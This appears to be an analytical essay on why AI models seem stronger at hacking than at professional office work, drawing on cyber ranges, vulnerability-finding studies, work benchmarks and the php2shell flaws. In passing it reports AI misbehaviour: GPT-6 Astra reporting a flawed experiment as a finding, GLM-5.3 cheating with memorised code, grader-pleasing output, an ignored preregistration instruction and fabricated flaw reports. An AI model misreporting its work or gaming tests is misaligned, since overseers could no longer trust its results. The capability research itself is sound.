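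Anthropic's search of open-source software ran into the same bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026 Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those real. Maintainers had fixed 97. If Anthropic sent the most convincing candidates for review first, a much smaller share of the remaining 21,119 could be real.

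Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw false positives in about 30% of cases across its products, though the rate fell as the models received more information about each product. Cisco found that making a model state its claims in a checkable form worked better than telling it to be careful.

An attacker has less need for this reviewing, because an exploit that fails in a private test costs the attacker only the tokens, while a false report wastes hours of a maintainer's time.

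### Recognising a flaw and finding it

If AI models succeed at hacking mainly because they can try many times, cheap models might match Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested part of this idea for AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Fort isolated the functions containing two flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed these functions to eight small or inexpensive models.

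All eight recognised the first flaw, a 17-year-old error in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on several small oversights that matter only in combination. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and another model explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, declared the OpenBSD code secure, even though the prompt had hinted at what to look for.

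After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when shown the repaired code. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version:

| Model | Flawed code: found the flaw | Repaired code: called it safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
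| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two thirds of the verdicts on safe code were false alarms. A program that called everything flawed would also have scored 100% on the first test. False alarms matter even more in a full search, where flaws are rare. If one function in a thousand has a flaw and a model wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones, it raises about 100 false alarms for every real flaw.

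Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) replies that finding the right code is the hard part. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and let each model try eight times. No model fully identified either flaw. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the wrong function all eight times. When Semgrep showed Opus 4.6 only the faulty function, it found at least two of the three parts of the problem every time. If Opus 4.6 had a decent independent chance of success on each try with the whole file, eight straight failures would be very unlikely, so a ninth try would probably have failed too.

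To address this, AISLE stopped asking the model to choose where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model with a short briefing on what the file does, then puts each suspected flaw through several rounds of sceptical review. In a test on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired version only once. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none. However, the test counted only false reports of that particular flaw.

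Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of candidates passed the model's own review, and Fort examined the top 30 to 40 more closely. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and another was a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still undecided. The API charges for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the tests came to under $100. Cheap models can evidently find real flaws by scanning a whole codebase, as long as someone checks the best candidates. Fort does not report that the OpenBSD scan rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

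The OpenBSD flaw has become the main test of how much repeated attempts can achieve. The programmer antirez argues that extra attempts stop helping once a model has explored every line of thought it can, and that a weak model could run forever without understanding how the OpenBSD oversights combine. On this view, small models that report the flaw are guessing from familiar patterns. The blog flyingpenguin (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic's claims, reports that Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty code in 1998, reproduced the finding with publicly available models and his own scaffold. This is compatible with antirez's argument, because the models Provos used include Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1, which are much stronger than GPT-OSS-120b, the model antirez names. The necessary level of ability may be lower than Anthropic's announcement suggested, but a model below that level would still fail however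 many times it tried.

### When a failed attempt ends the attack

Retries are valuable only while failure is cheap. On a live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm or crash the system the attacker needs. Suppose each failed try has a chance d of ending the attack. An agent that otherwise has unlimited tries passes a step with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.5 and 32 steps, even a small risk of detection adds up:

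| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of passing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 20% | 0.3% |

The Last Ones, which has no defenders, corresponds to the first row. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulated networks with AI defenders. In at least one arrangement, the defenders kept the attacker from capturing any flags. If real defenders can do the same, results from undefended ranges greatly overstate what an agent could achieve against a defended network.

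Attackers can avoid some of this risk by practising first. As Heelan points out, an agent can develop an exploit on its own copy of the software, fail any number of times, and use only the version that works. It cannot rehearse a whole intrusion this way, because it has to discover the victim's network while inside it. The argument from repeated attempts is therefore stronger for finding flaws and building exploits than for moving through a defended network unnoticed.

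Heelan compares that last task with the work of engineers who keep a company's live systems running, where one wrong command can delete a database. When Heelan wrote, no company appeared to have fully automated that job. Heelan suggests watching for one that does, because the same models would then be more likely to manage an intrusion in which mistakes have serious consequences.

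## Third explanation: professional work depends on scattered context and unstated standards

According to the third explanation, professional work is hard for AI because the information a worker needs is scattered across files and messages, or exists only in people's heads. Even with unlimited practice and retries, a model could write a useless report if it doesn't know what the client wants. In hacking, by contrast, a program's code and behaviour contain most of what an attacker needs to know.

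In one of Ethan Mollick's experiments, Fable 5.2 turned a keyboard into a games console on its first try. The apps that control the keyboard contained the details it needed. A poetry course took several rounds of correction. Mollick had asked for something fun and engaging, and the model couldn't learn from any file what he would enjoy.

Professional work makes four demands that hacking usually makes in a milder form:

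| Demand | In professional work | In an attack on software |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant facts | They are spread over files, emails and colleagues' memories | Most are in the code or show up in the program's behaviour |
| Inferring what someone wants | The brief leaves out much of what the client will care about | The attacker has one goal, such as control of a machine |
| Operating visual software | Design, 3D and presentation work needs it | A command line is usually enough |
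| Judging one's own output | This takes taste or knowledge of the field | The attack visibly works or fails |

Even official job descriptions leave out a good deal. Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their accounts into 202 statements about the work. Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* reports that 79 of these had no counterpart in O*NET, the US database of occupations. The missing tasks seem to be the less common ones, since O*NET covered 79% of the tasks that other workers reported. An office may also document a task well even if a national database omits it.

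### AA-Briefcase

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase to measure how models cope with scattered information. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey developed them over several months. The projects contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A single task can involve hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. The model has to produce deliverables such as financial models and board presentations.

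Each deliverable gets three grades. The first is based on a fixed marking list, which covers whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions. The other two come from comparing the work with another model's, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in June 2026, Fable 5 came first, but it met every item on the marking list for only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

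When weaker models failed, they had most often missed relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often did the task but overlooked some of its requirements, including ones in the original instructions. Wrong or unfinished analysis and poor formatting were common at every level. Artificial Analysis calculated each kind of mistake as a share of a group's failures, so the results don't show how many mistakes each group made.

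Artificial Analysis also worked out the smallest set of files a model had to read to pass each item. The top models, those that passed at least 30% of items overall, passed about 55% of the items that required only the instructions and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Pass rates fell further for weaker models.

A drop of 15 percentage points is substantial, but the models failed almost half of the items even when they had no files to search. If a task had five items and the model's chances on each were independent, a 40% chance per item would let it complete the whole task 1% of the time, and a 55% chance would raise that to only 5%. Items that draw on many files may also involve harder reasoning, in which case searching accounts for less than 15 points of the drop.

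Other evidence suggests that the best models are fairly good at finding facts. When Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business, it proposed a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The analyst firm Signal65 compared jobs on "governed" data, which an organisation keeps in order, with jobs on data left as found. Fable 5.1 completed all 160 jobs on governed data and 116 of 120 on as-found data. If the state of the data made no difference, all four failures would fall on the as-found data only about 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Signal65's jobs were evidently much easier than those in AA-Briefcase, and untidy data may matter more when the work is harder.

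Scores on AA-Briefcase have risen since June. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 was 146 points ahead of Fable 5 on the test's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. Most of the gain came from the marking list and the quality of the analysis. Presentation improved less, and Opus 5 was about 40 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on it. By early December, three newer Anthropic models led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, an updated version of the test:

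| Model | Released | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 1811 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1796 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1781 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1653 |

On the standard Elo scale, Sonnet 5.5's 158-point lead over Opus 5 would mean winning about 71% of direct comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because the test's rating also includes results from the marking list. More importantly, Elo ratings compare models with each other, so they show that the models have improved quickly but don't measure how many of the 91 tasks a manager would now accept.

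### Work that Epoch would send back

Artificial Analysis had to simulate companies, but Epoch AI could base its tasks on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and planning research projects. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

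Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65% of the marking list. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. They also warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their marks on the easier items. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

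The models did best on coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required them to infer a standard. For one graphic, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its style, but the model had to work out for itself which features mattered. It crammed in so much information that the chart no longer communicated effectively, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one.

Eleven tasks are a small sample, and an organisation with different standards might have accepted more of the work. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing it made the test harder, but also shows that a model's work can become usable quite suddenly. Epoch now partly automates chart-making. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier test, in February, in which a researcher there gave AI agents three tasks chosen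 to be difficult for them, and they failed all three.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which had never failed on Zero Energy, was one of the six models that fell short of Epoch's employee standard in November. Hong notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

### A faulty experiment reported as a finding

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes at Epoch shows why it is hard for a model to judge its own work. While running a pilot experiment to test other AI models, it set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer.

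A careful researcher would notice the empty answers, suspect that the limit caused them, and repeat those runs with a higher limit. GPT-6 Astra instead reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

The error could have changed the study's conclusion. If the models were right in 80% of the runs that finished, counting the unfinished runs as wrong would reduce their score to 62% (0.78 × 0.8). It could also change their ranking, because models that reason for longer would run out of tokens more often.

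Scattered context cannot explain this mistake, because GPT-6 Astra had chosen the limit itself and the evidence of the problem was in its own results. But the experiment ran to the end and produced a result that could go in a report, so nothing alerted it to the problem.

### Using software through a screen

Of the four demands, models have improved most clearly at operating visual software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

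Epoch found faster progress when it had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, by clicking on the screen. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players, according to Mantell and Stewart. The controls are presumably the same at every difficulty, so the model's remaining weakness is probably strategy rather than clicking.

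A model that plays a card game well may still struggle with 3D design software. The game's state appears in words and numbers, but a designer has to look at a shape from several angles and notice when it is wrong. Many failures on the Remote Labor Index involved this kind of visual checking. Better mouse control would help only if the model could also see what needed correcting.

### What Mollick and Mowshowitz report

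Two experienced users of the newest models describe similar problems. Their accounts are impressions rather than measurements, but they cover open-ended work that tests often leave out.

While building the poetry course, Fable 5.2 had other agents review every word and check the facts, but none of them objected that the first version was joyless. When Mollick complained, the model produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. It also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without considering what W. H. Auden, the poet whose 1941 course it was recreating, had said about them. The model corrected each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. In One Useful Thing, Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether such failures reflect a difference in taste, unclear instructions or a weakness in the AI.

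One failure was easier to classify because Mollick had stated the requirement explicitly. He told Fable 5.2 to preregister its research study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results. Strong models on AA-Briefcase also overlooked requirements stated in their instructions.

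Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI models in the newsletter thezvi, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". According to Mowshowitz, the model solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at working out what the user wants. It also tends to do more than the user asked for, and to produce what an AI grader would reward. The tendency to produce what a grader would reward fits the first explanation, since training on graders' opinions can teach a model to please them.

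The reactions Mowshowitz collected were mostly negative. The media company Every, whose 30-person team tried the model on their own work, reported that it wrote worse than before, could not vary its designs and stopped too soon when building complete software. People with difficult problems in mathematics and logic were much happier. Several preferred to have another model manage GPT-6.2 Astra and give it narrow assignments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

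The third explanation predicts this pattern, because the model did well when someone else had decided what the task was. However, the people who post reactions to a new model are not a representative sample. Mowshowitz also reports a contrary result. On the alignment part of GDPx, a separate AI test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%, largely because GPT-6.2 Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A model can evidently follow some workplace norms well and still misread what a particular user wants.

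### Attackers also face undocumented systems

The Astra models took over Zero Energy without any guide to its services, which is a problem for this explanation. Missing documentation alone therefore cannot make a task too hard for them.

The difference may be that an attacker can get answers from the target by sending it requests. A client's preferences are also undocumented, but the model can discover them only by asking the client or submitting work and waiting for a reaction. Epoch's test allowed neither. A new employee could have asked a colleague, so some of the models' poor performance may come from having nobody to ask. Letting models question Epoch's staff during the test would show how much of it does.

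An attacker also knows when the job is unfinished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, and a run could succeed only once the model had the administrator's credential. On AA-Briefcase, the model decides when to submit. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5, at its highest effort setting, averaged 36 minutes and 103 of the 500 allowed turns per task. Different models took the two tests, and a report may need less time than an intrusion. Still, a model that cannot tell what is wrong with its report has no reason to keep working on it.

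Some hacking tasks also depend on unstated intentions, because recognising a logic flaw requires knowing what the program's designers meant it to do. The explanation therefore applies to those tasks as well as to office work.

### How much instructions, memory and critics help

If the difficulty comes from missing information and poor self-assessment, developers and employers may be able to remove much of it without waiting for better models. They could write fuller instructions, let the model remember earlier work or have a second agent criticise its drafts.

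Fuller instructions help. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI's researchers shortened the requests, and Mollick's corrections took effect within minutes. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, includes a detailed brief for each assignment. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2 on this test, so although users accuse Astra of misreading them, it does well when the brief is explicit. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, which put part of an unstated standard into a file the model can read. But better instructions would not prevent every failure, because the top models on AA-Briefcase still failed about 45% of the items for which the instructions were sufficient.

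There is less evidence on memory. AA-Briefcase puts models at a disadvantage because its tasks build on one another from week to week, but a model begins each one without its own earlier submissions. An employee in the fourth week of a project would remember the first three. Giving models their old files would be easy, but they might not learn much from them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better with experience. The results suggest that they struggle to improve. It is uncertain how far this applies to office work, where just remembering a client's earlier complaint could be useful.

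Critic agents have a mixed record, though one improved work on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 also did slightly better on GDPval when it inspected its files and submitted the best of several versions. Artificial Analysis found that the two leaders in presentation on AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, looked at images of their work an average of 21 and 12 times per task, respectively, while Gemini 3.1 Pro looked about once every ten tasks. Errors such as misplaced labels are hard to correct without looking at the page, but these figures don't prove that checking caused the better results, because more capable models may check more often.

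Critics can also make work worse, as they did with Mollick's 182-page research paper. GPT-6 Pro twice found problems that needed fixing, but the revisions made the writing more convoluted and led to more revisions. Listing faults encourages the model to add material, and a good editor would also have told it what to cut.

Raising a model's effort setting helps up to a point. In July, Opus 5's rating on AA-Briefcase was 1223 at the lowest of its five effort settings and 1606 at the middle one. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest added only 27 points and increased the cost by 25%.

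For now, people supply much of the missing context. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic report on how the company's staff use AI. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as instructions, decisions or approval. Some of that waiting may have happened only because employees were busy elsewhere. But the share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

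## The sceptical view: much of the gap comes from how the tests are built

All three explanations assume that models really are much better at hacking than at office work. Much of the evidence for this comes from comparing success rates on different tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but matched the freelancer on only 20.8% of Remote Labor Index projects. Sceptics say these figures are not directly comparable because the two tests define success so differently.

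A run on Zero Energy succeeds if the model recovers one credential, even if it wasted ten hours or left traces that any security team would have noticed. On the Index, evaluators compare the finished work with a professional's, and crude prongs on a ring can be enough to fail it. If testers swapped these standards, they would ask security professionals whether a client would accept the model's intrusion and written report in place of a human tester's, and they would pass any floor plan that opens correctly and has the right dimensions. The same models would probably score lower on hacking and higher on design.

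### How a test's age affects its score

Testers usually write tests that current models mostly fail, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is best. Once models start to pass, testers write harder ones. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* gives this as the reason for the company's harder tests. Irregular reports that scores on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. By July 2026, companies and the US government were redesigning their tests, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

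A score therefore depends partly on how old the test is. Suppose testers write one test of hacking and one of office work, each hard enough that the best model scores 5%. Models then improve equally fast on both, and their odds of success grow sevenfold each year:

| Age of the test | Best model's score |
|---|---|
| New | 5% |
| 6 months | 12% |
| 1 year | 27% |
| 18 months | 49% |
| 2 years | 72% |

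If the hacking test is two years old and the office test is one year old, the best model will score 72% at hacking and 27% at office work, even though it has improved equally at both.

This kind of selection has lowered some scores for office work. The Remote Labor Index left out types of writing that AI could already do, and Epoch dropped a chart-making task for the same reason. But security testers select hard tasks too. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy range. Selecting such a hard task should have produced scores near zero, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, so selection can't explain why the Astra models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

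Models may also have seen the answers to older tests in training. Irregular put flaws into open-source code and had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, look for them. The model had memorised some of the code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. It gave the model an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already made in others. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, and cutting off internet access does not prevent it.

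OpenAI had a similar worry about GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in the same browser component that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, down from 78.5% on the old one. Some of the drop may have come from harder flaws rather than from lost familiarity, but the perfect score still greatly overstated how often GPT-6 Astra could exploit a fresh flaw in that browser.

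### Why the percentages have no common unit

Even two new tests with no leaked answers would not give comparable scores. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, but each extra mark on a maths test doesn't represent the same gain in ability. If Ana gets six questions right and Ben gets four, Ana is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better.

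A test score is evidence of a broader ability only if the score reflects the skill being tested and that skill reflects the broader ability. Loose connections are good enough for ranking, but not for measuring the size of a difference. Lewis compares this with football, where running speed helps but the greatest players do not run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals. Scores also have a floor and a ceiling, so a model that scores zero may still have some ability, and one that scores 100% may still have a lot to learn.

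The value of a given score also depends on the job. Lewis suggests that an autopilot that gives the right command 99% of the time is useless, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs on even a small share of its attempts would be transformative. Hacking is more like the search for breakthroughs because one success may be enough, but a client who can't check the work needs reliability closer to what an autopilot requires. A model that scored 40% on both kinds of test could therefore be dangerous at hacking and nearly useless to that client.

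Statisticians can try to put different tests on one scale. Epoch's index of AI capabilities does so by assuming that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% is one unit of ability, and so is a rise from 88% to 95%. But the two rises count as equal because of the curve chosen. Lewis points out that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fits Epoch's data about equally well. On that line, the rise from 27% to 50% would be more than three times as large as the rise from 88% to 95%.

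Time horizons use minutes instead of percentages, but minutes are not equal units of ability either. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute counted equally, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder, so steady progress in ability would make horizons grow exponentially.

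The acceleration that Epoch found around 2024 gave some support to the first explanation, but Lewis also offers another reading of it. Testers were then introducing many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, which separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests did, so steady progress could have looked like a speed-up. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, but if it is right, several measures could have shown a speed-up together because they shared a flaw.

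This argument rules out claims such as "five times better at hacking than at design", but it leaves open whether there is a real difference. Lewis accepts that people can often rank large gaps without a scale, for example, that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. But showing that models are further ahead in hacking than in office work requires evidence about particular jobs, not just two percentages.

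### What a lower bar does to work scores

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, measured how much the pass mark matters. The researchers used the US government's list of occupational tasks to collect about 12,000 realistic examples of more than 6,600 tasks, which they gave to 41 language models. People with experience of the work then made more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would view each response.

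| Lowest rating that passes | Meaning | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Usable without edits and just good enough | 60% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

The same responses can therefore score 60% or 27%, depending on the pass mark. At the lowest pass mark, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

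Hacking tests use something like the lowest of these pass marks, since a crude exploit counts if it works. Sceptics can therefore argue that a hacking score is more fairly compared with the 70% than with the 20.8% from the Remote Labor Index.

However, the MIT tasks suit language models unusually well. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI was likely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, and the models only had to produce text, not search through hundreds of files or build anything in 3D. The raters also imagined a manager's reaction instead of using the work themselves, so they could have missed errors that would appear later.

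The ratings still allow a rough estimate of how a lower pass mark would affect results elsewhere. Lowering it from "average worker" to "just good enough" multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.5. The same change would raise GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% on the Index to about 29%. Lowering it from "better than average" to "just good enough" multiplied the odds by about four, which would raise 20.8% to about 52%. The smaller change is the better comparison because the Index already requires only work as good as the freelancer's. A lower pass mark may affect scores for ring designs and floor plans differently from scores for text, but it seems unlikely to close the gap alone.

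One of the study's findings closely matches the Index. When a task took people ten times as long, the models' success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points from the 60% average. The steep decline that METR found on software tasks may therefore be unusual, which is another reason to be careful when comparing hacking horizons with office work.

### What realism does to hacking scores

AI models score lower on hacking tests when they get less guidance. In 2025 Irregular and the security company Wiz built ten web challenges modelled on real flaws and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. The models solved nine of the ten, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*. In another part of the study, the models had to find all ten flags across a collection of sites. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* reports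 that the models became much less effective when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves.

The flag also helps because it keeps an agent working after partial progress. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes how, without a clear sign of success, the agents tended to report nonexistent flaws and exaggerate minor ones.

In late 2025, Irregular found that models could usually choose a correct next command but often lost track of the network, drifted from their plan or failed to try another approach when one didn't work. That finding is now mostly out of date, because the Astra models largely overcame these problems on Zero Energy.

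Irregular designed FrontierCyber to be realistic and still have a clear measure of success. It tests models on real products such as phones, databases and routers. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduced the test in June 2026, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look, and a hidden flag appears only if the model achieves the objective. Testers can also detect partial progress. In one example from Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, they install an app with a unique name on a phone. A model with access only to the phone's browser should never learn that name, so if it does, it has probably got past one of the browser's limits.

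Irregular gave the same two models short, well-defined tasks, long scenarios and FrontierCyber's real systems. Success fell sharply as the tests became more realistic:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems (FrontierCyber) | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

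GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on real systems, which is much closer to its 20.8% on freelance projects than a perfect score is. Irregular also found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, which neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones measured.

But FrontierCyber is harder than most paid work. GPT-5.6 Sol found one database flaw that, by Irregular's estimate, would typically have taken an experienced specialist several days. The median project on the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 11.5 hours. A 38% success rate on such targets could reflect much greater ability than the same rate on freelance projects.

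### The php2shell flaws

In October 2026 a researcher working with GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The pair became known as php2shell. The PHP Foundation released fixes on 21 October, but nearly a week later 32.5 million services were still running vulnerable versions, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Many people expected a wave of break-ins.

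Hacktron, a security company, tested whether models could make use of the flaws. It gave five models a working exploit for one kind of server and had each adapt it to a different one, an isolated copy of a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. The other three models, all open-weight, failed after more than 18 hours each. GLM 5.3 came closest of these, with an exploit that worked on its own copy of the software but not on the target. Hacktron reports only one result per model, on a single target, so the test doesn't show how reliably either successful model could repeat the adaptation.

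There was no wave of confirmed break-ins in the first days. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses by 26 October. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoys set up to be easy to attack. The head of threat intelligence at the security firm watchTowr said that nobody was yet exploiting the flaws reliably across many different servers. On the same day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws known to be exploited.

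Soon afterwards, the security company Dream found that a group it suspects of links to China had picked out 240 vulnerable firewalls and compromised 24 of them, then got into a network connected to the US government. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that only about 10% of attempts succeeded, even though the attackers could learn many details of the devices in advance. They had prepared for nine versions of the software and rehearsed in a lab, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. The firewalls' maker, Palo Alto Networks, verified the findings and said the campaign had affected about 0.02% of its customers' devices. Dream also found traces of Claude Code and of tools set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but these don't show how much of the work AI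 did.

Sceptics could take the small number of known victims as a sign that the tests exaggerate what models can do. There are several other possible reasons for it:

- Motive: Hacktron points out that stolen data is hard to turn into money and that hackers risk prison.
- Access: OpenAI and Anthropic vet and monitor the people who use their strongest models for hacking, and the open-weight models that anyone can use failed Hacktron's test.
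- Difficulty: an exploit has to be adapted to each kind of server, so one success does not give an attacker millions of victims.
- Delay: Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

Limited motive, limited access and slow reporting would all keep the number of known victims low even if the best models could adapt the exploit to any server, so difficulty is the only explanation that has much to do with the models' abilities. Hacktron presents its points about motive and access as hypotheses, and its test only weakly supports the one about access.

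A badly built test can also make attackers look weaker than they are. During the php2shell alarm, someone offered a Bitcoin key to anyone who could break into a particular server, and the challenge went viral as supposed proof that people had exaggerated the danger. According to Hacktron, for roughly the first ten hours the server did not run the vulnerable code, so nobody could have succeeded.

### How much of the gap this view can explain

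Some of the evidence for hacking ability doesn't depend on scores, because it consists of real flaws that a model found in software. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Starting with an ordinary user's permissions, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular reproduced another flaw the model found, a serious one in a widely used database, in the latest version available at the time. Zero Energy was a simulation, but it also had no planted route.

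Some of the failures at professional work don't depend on a strict pass mark either. A client could not have used GPT-5.5's misshapen bathroom model even as a rough draft. Epoch's researchers would have had to correct GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment before anyone relied on it, whatever pass mark they set.

The sceptical view is strongest on the size of the gap. GPT-6 Astra's success rates on Zero Energy and the Remote Labor Index differ by 79 percentage points. The difference shrinks to 9 points if FrontierCyber replaces Zero Energy and the Index score is replaced by the rough estimate of 29% under a lower bar. The way testers build and mark their tests could therefore account for most of the difference in percentages.

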